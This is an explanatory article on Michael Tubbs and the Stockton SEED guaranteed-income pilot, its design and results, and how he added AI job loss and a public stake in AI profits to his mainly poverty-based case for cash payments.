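# Michael Tubbs on automation, AI job loss and guaranteed income

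## Michael Tubbs, the Stockton pilot and the automation argument for cash payments

Michael Tubbs is a Democratic politician from Stockton, California, a city of more than 300,000 people in the state's Central Valley. As mayor from 2017 to 2021, he launched the Stockton Economic Empowerment Demonstration (SEED), a pilot that gave 125 residents $500 a month to spend as they liked. Much of the enthusiasm for such payments then came from people in the technology industry who expected robots and software to eliminate jobs. Tubbs gave poverty as his main reason, and AI became a larger part of his argument for cash payments only some years later.

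### Tubbs's career

Tubbs, a Stockton native born in 1990, studied at Stanford and joined the city council in January 2013, at 22. In November 2016, at 26, he defeated the sitting mayor, Anthony Silva, in a runoff with about 71 percent of the vote and became Stockton's youngest mayor and its first Black mayor.

Stockton had gone bankrupt in 2012, the largest city in the country to do so before Detroit. SEED says in its discussion paper on the pilot's design that city leaders borrowed during the housing boom to build an arena and a new city hall, then cut police, fire services and retirees' health care after the crash, while unemployment passed 20 percent. When the payments began, one resident in four still lived in poverty. The median household income was $46,033, compared with $61,818 statewide.

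Tubbs led the March 2020 primary by a wide margin but lost the November runoff to Kevin Lincoln, a Republican, by 56.4 percent to 43.6. By then he had founded Mayors for a Guaranteed Income, a network of mayors who run or support pilots like Stockton's. He later advised Governor Gavin Newsom on economic mobility and founded End Poverty in California, a nonprofit that campaigns for anti-poverty policy.

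Tubbs ran for lieutenant governor in 2026. In California, candidates from all parties compete in one primary, and the top two advance to the November election. Tubbs did not advance. He finished fourth on June 2 with 13.3 percent, behind Fiona Ma, Gloria Romero and Josh Fryday, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Election Results* (2026). The California Secretary of State (2026) certified the primary on July 10, with 1,132,160 votes for Tubbs and his share unchanged. He finished first in San Joaquin County, which includes Stockton.

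### Guaranteed income and universal basic income

A guaranteed income is a regular cash payment with no conditions on work or spending, usually aimed at people with low or moderate incomes. A universal basic income (UBI) is the same kind of payment made to everyone, whatever their income. Tubbs and the press often use the two terms interchangeably.

A single mother who earns $30,000 a year in a warehouse would have $36,000 with either a guaranteed income of $500 a month for adults who earn less than $50,000 or a UBI of $500 a month for every adult. If she became a manager on $60,000, the guaranteed income would stop, while the UBI would continue and bring her to $66,000. If the warehouse then replaced its managers with software, she would still receive the UBI. The guaranteed income would have to start again, which could take months if the program used last year's tax return to check her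 income. But a UBI also goes to a great many people who don't need it, so it costs far more unless taxes take the money back from them.

SEED fits neither definition exactly. It covered only a small group of mostly low-income people, but it set no income limit for individual households, so the warehouse worker would have kept her $500 after the promotion.

### How SEED worked

To qualify, a person had to be at least 18 and live in a Stockton neighborhood where the median income was no higher than the city's median of $46,033. *Preliminary Analysis* (West, Castro Baker and colleagues, 2021), the evaluators' report on the first year, explains that the neighborhood rule steered money toward people who needed it without excluding any part of the city.

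The evaluators drew 4,200 addresses at random from those neighborhoods and mailed each an invitation. The letters named no one, so each household chose who would reply. Many people thought the offer was a scam, and some recipients later said they had torn up the letter and then taken it out of the garbage. SEED sent 1,200 letters first, got few replies, and added handwritten notes from its staff to some of the next 3,000.

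In the end 478 people completed the application, about 11 percent of the addresses, and a computer assigned them to groups at random. West and Castro (2023), in *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, count 131 people in the group that received money, 200 in a control group that answered the same surveys without receiving the $500, and 147 in a separate administrative control group. The usual figure of 125 recipients leaves out a few extra people whom SEED enrolled in case illness forced others to leave. Random assignment makes the comparison useful because the groups differed only by chance before the first payment. It can't correct for differences between the applicants and the other 89 percent of households, who may have been more suspicious or less short of cash.

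Of the 125 recipients, 100 made up the core research sample. The other 25 agreed to talk publicly about their lives on the program, and the researchers kept their interviews separate from the rest. SEED wanted those stories because its staff believed statistics alone would not change what Americans think about poor people.

SEED sent the money around the 15th of each month because residents had said that rent is due at the start of the month and food benefits tend to run out before the end. It used prepaid debit cards because nearly a tenth of residents had no bank account. Extra income can also cost a family its existing benefits, so SEED obtained a county waiver for one welfare program, offered advice on the others, and kept a fund to repay unexpected losses. The payments came on top of the existing safety net. They totaled $6,000 a year, or about 13 percent of the city's median household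 income.

Published accounts give different lengths for the pilot because the plan kept changing. Early in 2018, KQED's *Stockton Gets Ready to Experiment With Universal Basic Income* described one year of payments to several dozen families. When payments began in February 2019, the plan was for 18 months, and SEED's online dashboard continued to show that figure. On May 28, 2020, during the pandemic, Tubbs announced six more months. Basic Income Today's *Stockton Extends its Universal Basic Income Pilot* credits the extension to a large donation from the philanthropist Carol Tolan. The pilot ultimately lasted 24 months, according to its evaluators, West and colleagues, and West and Castro date the final payment to February 2021.

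All the money was private. The largest donor was the Economic Security Project, a nonprofit that promotes cash payments and whose founders include Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook. The magazine Governing reported a grant of $1 million from the project and about $200,000 from other donors. Together, these would have just covered the $1,125,000 needed to pay 125 people for 18 months. The public radio newsroom LAist later reported a total budget of $3 million, most of it from the project. The project had picked Stockton partly because, its co-founder Natalie Foster said, the city "really looks like America." Foster and the project's executive director sat with Tubbs on SEED's five-member advisory board. A separate grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid for the evaluation.

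### The automation argument

The idea that cash payments could address technological unemployment, or job loss caused by automation, was already popular when Tubbs announced SEED in October 2017. The argument starts from the fact that most households live on wages and have little other income. When a company replaces a worker with a machine, the work still gets done, but the worker's pay goes to the machine's owner, or to customers through lower prices.

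A hypothetical warehouse employs 100 packers at $35,000 each, for a total of $3.5 million a year. The company replaces them with machines that do the same work for $1.5 million a year. It saves $2 million a year, and 100 households lose that income. A tax on half of the savings could pay each former packer $10,000 a year and still leave the owners $1 million a year better off. On this view, automation makes society richer but disrupts the usual way of sharing wealth, and cash payments can share the gains without giving up the machines. Even the entire savings would replace only $20,000 of each $35,000 wage, so full replacement would require much cheaper machines or money from another tax.

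In 2016 Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches startups, and he later became chief executive of OpenAI. In *Basic Income*, Altman (2016) offered to pay for a study of what he defined as "giving people enough money to live on with no strings attached." He expected technology to go on eliminating traditional jobs while creating great new wealth, and thought some form of basic income would follow. He argued for starting the study at once because people had discussed the idea at length but collected very little data on how it would work in the United States. Later that year, in an interview with the radio program Marketplace (2016), he ranked automation with the industrial and agricultural revolutions.

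Altman complained about the bureaucracy and qualification rules in existing programs, and his complaint has more force if the prediction about jobs is right. Unemployment insurance runs out after some months, on the assumption that another job will turn up. Retraining works only if somebody can tell which occupations will last. Benefits that require work are of little use to people who can't find any. An unconditional payment avoids all three problems, since nobody running it needs to know whose job will go next.

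Altman discussed ownership in a companion essay, where he foresaw a "smaller and smaller number of people creating more and more of the wealth." Baird and Mendonca quoted that line in *Silicon Valley's Unchecked Arrogance* and objected to a vision in which technologists build the future and everyone else joins an "idle class" that lives on payments. They asked why the industry didn't help people build wealth of their own. Their complaint is about who would hold power afterward, not whether the forecast is right, and a monthly check would not change who owns the machines.

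Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur, made the argument in the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries. He told voters that automation had already emptied factories across the Midwest and would soon reach truck drivers, shop workers and call centers. He proposed giving every American adult $1,000 a month, regardless of income. KQED reported the cost as $2.8 trillion a year, or $12,000 each for about 233 million people. Yang planned to raise part of the money through a new tax on the goods and services that businesses sell, and to shrink some existing assistance programs. The tax fits his diagnosis well because the government could still collect it from companies that had replaced their workers with machines.

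The automation argument for cash payments depends on the forecast that machines will remove more work than they create. Earlier waves of machinery destroyed whole occupations, and people moved into new ones. Supporters of the argument said that this time software could spread through many occupations at once, faster than workers could retrain. In 2017 neither supporters nor skeptics had much evidence about AI's effects in particular, and people on both sides relied on projections. Coverage of Stockton most often cited an estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, that automation could eliminate between 39 million and 73 million American jobs by 2030.

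### Stockton in the press

Reporters could easily link Stockton's cash program to automation because a 27-year-old mayor, 90 minutes from Silicon Valley, had announced it with money from a Facebook founder's organization. The clearest example is *Universal Basic Income Is Coming to California as Automation Looms*, from the travel site Culture Trip. The article introduced Stockton's plan as the latest answer to "the looming job shortage brought on by automation," cited the McKinsey range, and illustrated the danger with robots in Amazon's warehouses. It also reported that every resident would eventually receive an income from the city, which was never SEED's aim.

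Other outlets made the link more loosely. KQED's early report opened with a list of Stockton's troubles that included "the looming threat of automation," stagnant wages and rising housing costs. The Nation wrote that millions of jobs were at risk and that UBI appealed most in cities close to the source of automation, then turned to Stockton in the next paragraph. MEL Magazine introduced an interview with Tubbs by saying that the topics included why a basic income was especially necessary as more jobs became automated. Automation did come up when Tubbs talked to reporters, then, even if he didn't base the program on it.

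The press had some grounds for the association. Foster told Governing that the technology world's interest in UBI "started with people worried about robots." Y Combinator was preparing its own trial, which would pay some people $1,000 a month and a comparison group $50. But the plan Hughes was promoting nationally would have done little for people who lost their jobs to robots, because it covered only those who were working. As Culture Trip described it, the government would pay $500 a month to working Americans who earned less than $50,000, at a cost of $290 billion a year.

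In June 2018 The Christian Science Monitor's *California city mayor proposes to combat poverty with guaranteed income* left robots out of the headline and presented the same $500 as help for people who were already poor. BuzzFeed News' *Basic Income Isn't Just About Robots, Says Mayor Who Just Launched Pilot* reported that Tubbs told a conference in San Francisco the program was not a response to technology. SEED's 18-page discussion paper has one short paragraph on automation. That paragraph repeats the low end of McKinsey's range and adds that automation will "claim 47% of jobs" in the coming decades, which misreads a well-known estimate of how many jobs machines might be technically able to do. The rest of the paper is about the bills and unsteady paychecks Stockton's residents already faced.

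## Why Tubbs put poverty ahead of automation

Tubbs stated his motive most directly in Spotlight on Poverty's *A Basic Income Pilot in America*, an interview he gave before the pilot began. Asked what appealed to him about a basic income, he said his motive was "not primarily the threat of automation but rather social justice." He added that those with the hardest jobs often earn the least. The interview is undated, but its details suggest it took place in the first eight months of 2018. Tubbs still hoped to start payments that fall or early the next year. BIEN (2018), an international basic income network, reported that SEED released its discussion paper on August 20 and expected to make the first payments in February.

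He had made the same argument from the start. At the announcement in October 2017, he told reporters that basic income was about "today, when working people can't afford rent," according to BuzzFeed News. In 2018 he told Wilson, in *Stockton Mayor Michael Tubbs on His ‘Calling’ to Turn His Hometown Around*, that he approached it from a "social-justice, here-and-now perspective." Unlike Yang's case for $1,000 a month, which depends on a forecast about jobs, Tubbs's case would hold even if automation took no jobs in Stockton, because it rests on people who already worked and still couldn't pay their bills.

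### From low pay to unconditional cash

Tubbs thought hard work did not reliably pay the bills, so a job alone might not be enough to lift someone out of poverty. In Business Insider's *A California city is launching the first US experiment in basic income*, he cited farmworkers and the Uber and Lyft drivers who spend up to 12 hours a day on the road. "You can't be lazy doing that kind of work," he said.

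The phrase "people who work the hardest" describes only some of SEED's recipients. West and Castro report that 40 percent of them had a full-time or part-time job at the start. Another 23 percent were disabled, 11 percent stayed home to care for family, and 13 percent were unemployed. A raise for farmworkers and drivers would not have directly helped most of these people, which is a reason to prefer a payment with no work requirement.

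Low pay alone doesn't justify giving people cash, since a government could raise the minimum wage instead. New America's *A Universal Basic Income Would Set the Terms of a Progressive Agenda* (2017) takes this objection further, warning that a payment too small to live on might simply subsidize employers who pay badly. It also includes a reply from Andy Stern, a former union president, who called basic income a "personal strike fund" because workers with some other income can turn down bad jobs. One SEED recipient, Brendan, told the researchers he would not put himself through minimum-wage work again. But 125 recipients are too few to affect a city's wages, so SEED could not settle the question. Its evaluators recommended a higher minimum wage alongside guaranteed income.

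The case for cash in particular is that households without savings struggle to cover unexpected expenses. Tubbs often said that one in two Americans could not afford a $400 emergency. In SEED's surveys, this included anyone who would have to borrow, sell something or carry the debt on a credit card, as well as people who couldn't pay at all. By that definition, three-quarters of SEED's participants could not afford the emergency when payments began. Tubbs also used the statistic to help set the size of the payment. In Radical Imagination's *Guaranteed Income with Stockton, California Mayor Michael Tubbs*, a 2019 podcast, he said he had also considered his own utility bills, about $500 a month, and the size of an existing tax credit for low-paid workers.

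Households without savings also have to cope with income volatility, or large changes in income from month to month. SEED cited JPMorgan Chase Institute research in which as many as 89 percent of Americans had their income change by more than 5 percent between months, and 60 percent had their spending change by more than 30 percent. Hourly workers whose shifts change every week can't plan for a bill that arrives in a month when they earn less.

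Restricted aid is a poor fit for this kind of life. Suppose a family receives $300 a month in food benefits and its car battery dies. It can't buy a new one with the benefits, and without the car a parent misses shifts. The family may sell some of the benefits at a discount to pay for the battery, and eat less. With $300 in cash, it could buy the battery and spend the rest on food. Tubbs told Kaufmann, in *A Young Mayor Makes the Case for a Guaranteed Income*, that he had grown up with people who sold their food stamps for reasons like this. He said no official was "smart enough" to foresee every reason somebody might need $500 in a given month.

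This argument would hold even for a generous and well-run agency, because the family still knows more about what it needs each month. It works best for small, urgent and irregular costs, and less well for things a poor family can't buy with $500 in any month, such as a better school or a cheaper housing market. Tubbs accepted that limit, telling Spotlight on Poverty that basic income was "not a panacea." At the announcement, he promised that SEED would "enhance" the safety net rather than "replace" it, New America reported. The promise mattered because some conservative basic income plans would have paid for it by ending other aid to the poor.

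Tubbs's favorite example was his mother. In Capital & Main's *There’s a Real, Live Plan to End Poverty in California*, he recalled that she had him at 16 and raised him alone, at first on welfare, while his father was in prison. She worked overtime and weekends, borrowed from people she knew, and still couldn't be sure of paying the bills. He told Wilson that she had trouble getting promoted because she lacked the education, though she could do the work. He remembered that she left check-cashing shops upset at what they charged, and that he was relieved she could now pay for things. He told Spotlight on Poverty that she "wouldn't want someone telling her how to spend $500" and would have found ways to help her family that no rule could anticipate.

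### Martin Luther King's proposal

Tubbs first met the idea of a guaranteed income as a Stanford freshman, in Martin Luther King Jr.'s *Where Do We Go from Here: Chaos or Community?* (1967). He told Radical Imagination that King thought better schools, housing and health care were all necessary, but that the way to deal with poverty itself was to guarantee people an income. The Nation's *‘Let’s Give Them Money’* quotes King's call for "the total, direct and immediate abolition of poverty."

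King wanted far more than $500 a month. According to Tubbs, King would have tied the payment to the national median income and raised it every year. If it were tied to Stockton's median household income instead, it would have been about $3,800 a month per household. SEED tested King's principle with a small fraction of that amount, so its results can't show what his version would do.

Other activists in the 1960s shared King's support for a guaranteed income. In 1967, according to New America, the National Welfare Rights Organization, a coalition of welfare recipients led by Black women, demanded "decent income as a right" and stressed the unpaid care that poor women provided. King and the Black Panthers called for full employment as well as a guaranteed income, whereas the technology industry's version starts from the expectation that jobs will run out. Tubbs told reporters in 2017 that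 he had learned about guaranteed income from King's book, not from Silicon Valley, and he wondered why most accounts of King's life left the idea out.

### The fear that people would waste the money

Critics told Tubbs that poor people "won't use the money well" or would stop working. One version of the worry about waste is reasonable. Unlike a food benefit, cash doesn't guarantee that public money buys food, and a taxpayer who agrees to feed a child has not agreed to pay for whatever the parent chooses.

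Tubbs was skeptical too when his staff first proposed giving people money. He told KCRW in 2020 that he had replied, "That's crazy." He said he changed his mind after reading about cash programs in Canada, in Kenya, among Native American tribes, and in Tennessee after wildfires. He then thought about his own salary. He told Kaufmann that nobody told him how to spend it, and that he sometimes spent what was left over on things he merely wanted. He would ask skeptics, "Do you trust yourself?" He conceded to Radical Imagination that people might occasionally buy a television or a pair of Jordans, but said that most of the time they would pay their bills.

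The appeal to fairness answers only part of the objection, because Tubbs earned his salary and a taxpayer may still want conditions on a grant. But SEED could test his prediction about bills. In March 2019 he told KQED that he took on the pilot partly because he knew of "a lot of tropes around poor people that are just not true."

SEED loaded the money onto debit cards, so the evaluators could sort purchases by type of store. West and colleagues found that 37 percent of tracked spending in the first year went to food, 23 percent to general merchandise, 11 percent to utilities and 9 percent to car care. Some of the general merchandise was probably food too, since much of it came from stores like Walmart and Costco. Alcohol and tobacco made up less than 1 percent. Stacia Martin-West, one of the two lead evaluators, had already described the choices to Holder (2019) as "really rational."

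However, the records don't show how recipients spent about 40 percent of the money, which they withdrew as cash or moved to a bank account. In interviews, some said they paid rent in cash or kept all their money in one account. Others distrusted the card or feared that SEED would end early, as a basic income program in Ontario had. Even the tracked purchases don't show exactly what the payments changed, because a person who buys groceries with the card can spend other money on something else. Still, the evidence favors Tubbs, since nothing in the records or interviews suggests widespread waste.

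### SEED's results

West and Castro compared 110 of the 131 recipients with 198 of the 200 people in the control group, after leaving out those who withdrew and 14 members of the group that spoke publicly. Fewer people answered each survey. The table combines West and Castro's results with the full-time employment and first-year emergency figures from West and colleagues.

| Measure | Recipients, first year | Control group, first year | Recipients, second year | Control group, second year |
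|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income volatility | 19% | 26% | 22% | 25% |
| Employed full time | 40% (from 28%) | 37% (from 32%) | – | – |
| Could cover a $400 emergency | 52% (from 25%) | 28% (from 25%) | about 50% | about 40% |
| Psychological distress, from 10 (least) to 50 | 18.4 (from 21.3) | 21.4 (from 20.8) | 20.3 | 23.1 |

The first year ended in February 2020, just before the pandemic, and the second in February 2021.

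The income volatility percentages measure the typical monthly swing in income relative to average income. Someone who averages $2,000 a month with volatility of 25 percent sees a typical swing of $500. Recipients had steadier incomes in the first year, but adding a fixed payment to their income could account for most of the gap. A household with $1,900 a month, close to the recipients' median, and volatility of 26 percent has swings of about $494. A fixed $500 raises its monthly income to $2,400 without changing the swings, so volatility falls to about 21 percent. That is a real benefit to a family with bills to pay, but it doesn't mean that anyone's earnings became steadier.

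The statistical evidence is also weak. West and Castro tested only for a fall in volatility and found a 3.9 percent chance of a gap this large if the payments had made no difference. A test for a change in either direction would roughly double that figure, putting it above the usual 5 percent cutoff. The second-year gap was small enough to be due to chance. The first-year report had given much higher volatility, 46.4 percent for recipients and 67.5 percent for the control group, though the ratio between the groups was similar.

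Full-time work rose by 12 percentage points among SEED recipients and by 5 in the control group, a difference of 7 points. The final paper used a broader measure that left out retired, disabled and student participants and counted family caregivers as employed. On that measure, the groups did not differ significantly in any period. The first-year comparison included only 46 recipients and 65 people in the control group, too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The results show no sign that people quit work in large numbers, but they don't establish that cash helps people find jobs.

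The interviews do suggest how it might. In Stanford eCorner's *Security Breeds Opportunity* (2020), Tubbs described a recipient named Tomas who was paid by the hour and would have lost $200 by taking time off for a job interview. The $500 covered the loss, and he got a better job with shorter hours. Another man had been eligible to seek a real estate license for more than a year but couldn't afford the time off work to complete it.

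The evaluators measured anxiety and depression with a standard questionnaire, on which a score below 20 means a person is probably well and 20 to 24 indicates a mild disorder. Recipients' average score fell from the mild range to below 20 during the first year, and the control group's did not. This result is stronger than the one on employment because the difference was statistically significant in the final paper, based on answers from 87 recipients and 88 people in the control group. Recipients also reported more energy and less pain.

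During the pandemic both groups grew more distressed, and recipients' average rose back above 20. West and Castro found no significant effect for that year, but their test compared changes since February 2020, so it measured whether recipients' advantage had grown. The gap between the group averages was nearly as wide as before. By August 2021, six months after the last payment, recipients no longer had the lower average, at 22.0 compared with 21.0 for the control group.

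SEED recipients' advantage in covering a $400 emergency also shrank, mainly because the control group improved. By August 2021, about half of each group could cover one. Federal relief may explain some of this. The federal government had sent out three rounds of pandemic payments by March 2021, so the control group had also received extra cash, though less than SEED recipients had.

Dropout weakens all the later results. By the end, the evaluators had answers from about 55 percent of recipients and 35 percent of the control group. Participants' initial characteristics did not predict who would drop out, but West and Castro acknowledge that dropouts may have fared differently from those who stayed. They also note that people afraid of losing other benefits probably ignored the invitation, and that the findings apply only to neighborhoods like those they sampled.

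Tubbs was less cautious when the first-year results came out in March 2021. He told Ratnesar in *The Big Question* that the sample was "large enough to generalize" and that recipients had coped with the pandemic better than others. Those results stopped in February 2020. In 2023, West and Castro concluded that recipients had entered the pandemic healthier and more secure, but called the effects during it "inconclusive."

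### Tubbs's argument from 2020 to 2023

Tubbs made few remarks about automation in these years. It doesn't come up in his Stanford talk of August 2020, the interview with Ratnesar, or his 2022 conversation in Capital & Main with the sociologist Manuel Pastor about ending poverty in California. An interviewer for WNYC Studios' *Michael Tubbs Has A Message for All Of US* described his 2021 memoir, *The Deeper the Roots*, as an account of his life and the values that led him into politics. In October 2019, TED's *Michael Tubbs on politics as a force for good* introduced basic income as a way to free people from poverty.

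SEED's discussion paper is a partial exception because it has one paragraph on automation, but that paragraph may not date from 2018. The version on SEED's website mentions events of November 2019, so SEED revised the paper at least once after BIEN described it.

His main theme hardly changed. *Michael Tubbs on universal basic income* (Shapiro and Loya, 2019), a Guardian article from March 2019, quoted him in its headline: "The issue with poverty is a lack of cash." After the 2022 midterm elections, when more than 100 guaranteed income pilots were under way, he told Raw Story that "cash solves the lack of cash."

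His view of how to persuade people did change. He told reporters in Center for Health Journalism's *Stockton’s pathbreaking former mayor has learned a few lessons about storytelling* (2021) that as a councilman he had expected data to decide arguments, but had learned that "being right wasn't enough." In an essay for NBC News, excerpted in Spotlight on Poverty's *Fixing America’s Poverty Problem Starts with Telling a New Story*, he argued that cash programs could succeed only if Americans gave up the story that poor people are lazy or corrupt. A forecast about robots would have done little to change that story, because it might win sympathy for people who lose good jobs in the future without changing beliefs about people who are poor today.

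The pandemic gave Tubbs a second reason to support cash payments. In *Michael Tubbs on the potential of guaranteed-income programmes*, an essay for The Economist, he wrote that Tomas Vargas Jr., a recipient, lost his job at an airport in March 2020. Unemployment assistance took weeks to arrive, and the $500 helped with rent, food and bills in the meantime. Tubbs added that "a sudden job loss for any other reason" could have pushed Vargas, and most Americans, into eviction and debt.

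That reasoning would cover a worker who loses a job to software, though Tubbs didn't mention one. He didn't mention such workers in March 2021 either, when he told Ratnesar that guaranteed income was "part of pandemic preparedness" and could also soften the shock of wildfires, hurricanes and the recent energy crisis in Texas. He suggested paying for it by reversing tax cuts, taxing cannabis, cutting military spending or creating a data dividend, a payment to the public funded by charging companies for the value they draw from people's data. He justified the dividend by saying that people should own some of the wealth they create online.

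## How AI job loss entered his argument

In 2021 Tubbs recommended guaranteed income as protection against pandemics, wildfires and energy crises. By 2024 he had added AI to the list and wanted governments to set up payments before it displaced workers. In 2025 he also argued that the public should own part of AI because people's data and experiences make it valuable, a claim that doesn't depend on whether AI displaces workers.

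### Payments before the layoffs

Tubbs told CNN in 2024 that the country should prepare before people lost their jobs, because "we don't really do a good job at designing policies" in a crisis. "Let's get the guardrails in place now," he said, so that the country would be "better positioned" when the losses came (Thorbecke, *AI is threatening Americans’ jobs. Could guaranteed income provide a safety net?*).

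The argument depends on how long it takes to start paying people. A government has to pass a law, find the money, decide who qualifies, reach those people, and make sure the payments don't cost them their other benefits. SEED took 16 months from announcement to first payment, even though it paid only 125 people, used private money, and did not need a legislature's approval. Some of that time went into designing the research. Still, if a similar government program took as long, a worker who lost her job on the day it was announced would miss $8,000 in payments.

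Tubbs ran into the same problem at the state level. In *Why Government Feels Broken* (2026), a podcast from the government technology nonprofit Code for America, he recalled discussions about a statewide guaranteed income. California first had to change its policies so that its tax agency could send out the money. "To do the sexy stuff, we have to do the unsexy stuff first," he said. The example supports what he told CNN, though he wasn't talking about AI and jobs.

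Monthly payments to people whose incomes had just collapsed would be harder to organize than the pandemic stimulus payments. The federal government sent those to most households without having a guaranteed income in place, which seems to count against Tubbs, and he likes to point out that President Trump signed 166 million stimulus checks. But the payments were occasional, and the tax authorities already had records for most recipients.

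The pandemic suggests that a government could prepare by passing the law and building the payment system in advance, but starting payments only when unemployment reached an agreed level. This would address Tubbs's worry about bad policy made in a hurry, and it would cost very little until payments began. To show that payments should start now, he needs another reason, and he has one in his older argument about poverty. Even if AI destroyed few jobs, the money would still have gone to people who couldn't cover an emergency.

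Tubbs's case for guaranteed income relies on poverty, which limits what AI job loss adds to it. A voter who opposes giving cash to poor people today could accept everything he says about preparation and still ask only for a program that stays dormant for now.

Thorbecke reports that Tubbs wanted planning to begin before AI took 40 percent of the world's jobs. This overstates the International Monetary Fund estimate she cites, which was that AI could affect 40 percent of jobs, not necessarily eliminate them. Even a much smaller loss would justify preparing, because no program yet existed to handle it.

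Tubbs still held the view he expressed in 2018, that social justice mattered more to him than automation. When he spoke to CNN, he again brought up his mother and King's book. In July 2024 he told Axios that fighting poverty would be the cornerstone of his campaign for lieutenant governor (*Progressive hero seeks political comeback in California*, 2024).

### A share of what AI earns

In 2025, Tubbs argued in The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* that everyone should have an ownership stake because "AI's worth is created by all of our data, all of our experiences." He added, "People who are going to be harmed have to have an ownership stake."

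Those two remarks give different reasons for a public stake, and the reasons favor different people. If the public deserves a stake because it supplied the data, it deserves one even if AI harms no one, and a nurse whose job is safe has as strong a claim as a translator who has lost all her clients. If the stake is compensation for harm, the translator has a claim and the nurse may not.

If an AI company earned $50 billion a year from models trained on what the public has written, and nobody lost a job, the public would still be owed part of that money under Tubbs's first reason. If another company trained its models entirely on material it produced itself, and millions of people lost their jobs to those models, the claim based on data would be weak. But the displaced workers would need money just as badly, and the case for preparing payments in advance would be just as strong.

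The first example also shows that a valid claim might bring little money. A public stake of 10 percent would yield $5 billion a year, or about $21 for each of the 233 million adults in Yang's plan. Paying each of them $500 a month would cost about $1.4 trillion a year. The ownership argument could therefore hold even if AI destroyed few jobs, but it would support large payments only if AI became far more profitable. That could happen if AI did much more of the work that people are now paid to do.

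Alaska offers a precedent for sharing wealth without requiring proof of job loss, since it pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil revenue. The comparison is imperfect because the state owned the oil before anyone drilled for it, while nobody has settled who owns the value in billions of web pages, photographs and conversations.

AI companies can also reply that they pay for the chips, electricity and researchers a model needs besides data, and that many people wrote their posts for free and received free services in return. It's hard to say what any one person contributed, because a model trained without that person's writing would be almost identical. But without anyone's writing, there would be no such model. That favors a collective claim over millions of individual ones, and an equal payment is a natural way to honor it. A novelist might still object that she supplied several books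 and would receive no more than someone who had never posted anything.

The argument for ownership over a simpler monthly check depends on who receives the gains from AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The New Republic that most of them would probably go to the owners of the technology. If so, a fixed $500 would shrink as a share of the economy's wealth, while a percentage stake would grow with profits. Ownership would also partly address Baird and Mendonca's complaint that technologists want to own the future and pay everyone else an allowance.

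Other people reached similar conclusions in 2026. Altman said in May that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). He now prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give each citizen a share of AI's computing power. Newsom, whom Tubbs used to advise, called in June for the US government to own a stake in AI companies (Fortune, 2026). In Texas, the Senate candidate James Talarico proposed an "AI dividend" and told a crowd that "we want our royalty checks" (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an "AI Dividend" at the Center*). A royalty is payment for using someone's work, so Talarico's reason, like the first of Tubbs's, would still hold under full employment.

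Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a different reason for cash payments, one that depends on AI causing job losses. Knight quotes him as saying that long-term income support would probably be necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. He suggested paying for it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains.

### The 2026 campaign

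Tubbs connected AI to jobs most clearly during the campaign in an interview with L.A. Focus magazine. He warned of widespread displacement and said the state should respond with worker retraining, corporate accountability and guaranteed income. "Doing nothing isn't an option," he said. The magazine paraphrased the rest of his remarks and didn't explain what companies would be accountable for. Guaranteed income can support retraining because people still have to pay rent while they take a course. Vargas, the SEED recipient who found a better job, had made that point to CNN about workers whose jobs are exposed to AI.

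In the same interview, Tubbs said that guaranteed income should "100 percent" be scaled up, but his reason was that hard-working people couldn't afford housing or childcare. He gave that reason repeatedly in 2026. In March he told Fox News that the country was "unaffordable for working people" (Nelson, 2026, *Mayors for a Guaranteed Income push to solve affordability crisis*). A White House spokesman answered that Americans needed jobs and investment instead of "handouts." According to Local News Matters, Tubbs responded by bringing up Trump's own checks and calling guaranteed income a lifesaver for people who can't afford basic necessities, rather than arguing that AI might take those jobs.

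His written answers to GrowSF, a San Francisco group that endorses candidates, are the clearest contrast with the AI argument. In Tubbs (2026), *Questionnaire for June 2026 Primary Election*, he listed his priorities as housing, the cost of college, and economic mobility. When GrowSF asked for an "out there" change he would make if he could, he chose UBI, because the pandemic had shown how many Californians were "living on the edge." GrowSF didn't ask about AI, and he never mentioned it, even when asked for the most important long-term challenge of the next decade, which he said was "Housing and affordability."

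In his paid statement in the state's voter guide (California Secretary of State, *Lieutenant Governor Candidate Statements*), Tubbs promised to champion guaranteed income "to end poverty and prevent homelessness," again without mentioning AI. He would probably have mentioned it there if he thought it was his best argument for guaranteed income.

Tubbs also sees uses for AI in city government. He told Code for America that he was building a tool called Civic AI, which would search a city's old plans and records and help staff write reports and grant applications, and that a couple of cities were already trying it. He expected it to give employees more time in the community and to preserve knowledge that would otherwise leave with retiring staff. His hopes for the tool are compatible with his warning about displacement, because the outcome depends on what employers do with the time saved. A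 mayor with a budget deficit might employ fewer people instead.

Four days before the primary, the Bloomberg columnist Erika D. Smith brought Tubbs into the debate over AI and the economy. Her column, *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy* (Smith, 2026), began with Stockton and quoted Tubbs as saying that the pilot "catalyzed the movement." She added that Republican efforts to ban such programs had since left the movement barely surviving. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and later Talarico's opponent, had sued Harris County over its guaranteed income program in 2024, and Republican opposition continued despite new interest in AI.

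Tubbs does not appear to have made any widely reported statement about AI and cash payments since he lost the primary in June.

### Data dividends and AI taxes

Tubbs has suggested many ways to fund a guaranteed income, and his lists have changed more than his reasons have. Radical Imagination recorded the first list in 2019, and Thorbecke reported another in 2024. The latest comes from an April 2026 interview with California Black Media, published as Henderson's *You have to be bold*.

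| Year | Sources of money he suggested | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Data taxes, a financial transaction tax, a wealth tax, a carbon tax | Guaranteed income |
| 2024 | A tax on cannabis after federal legalization, a data dividend, a robot tax or AI tax | Guaranteed income, ultimately paid for by the federal government |
| 2026 | A data dividend, higher property taxes on businesses, an extension of a state income tax on high earners | His priorities on homelessness and poverty in California |

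Only the charge for data appears in all three years. It was also among the ideas he gave Ratnesar in 2021, so it predates his argument about AI job loss. The idea was already familiar in California. Mehrotra (2019) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Google, Facebook to Share Profits* that Newsom had proposed a "digital dividend" in February 2019. The targets then were companies that made money from personal data, mainly through advertising. By 2026 Tubbs had updated the justification, telling Henderson that "data powers AI and tech profits."

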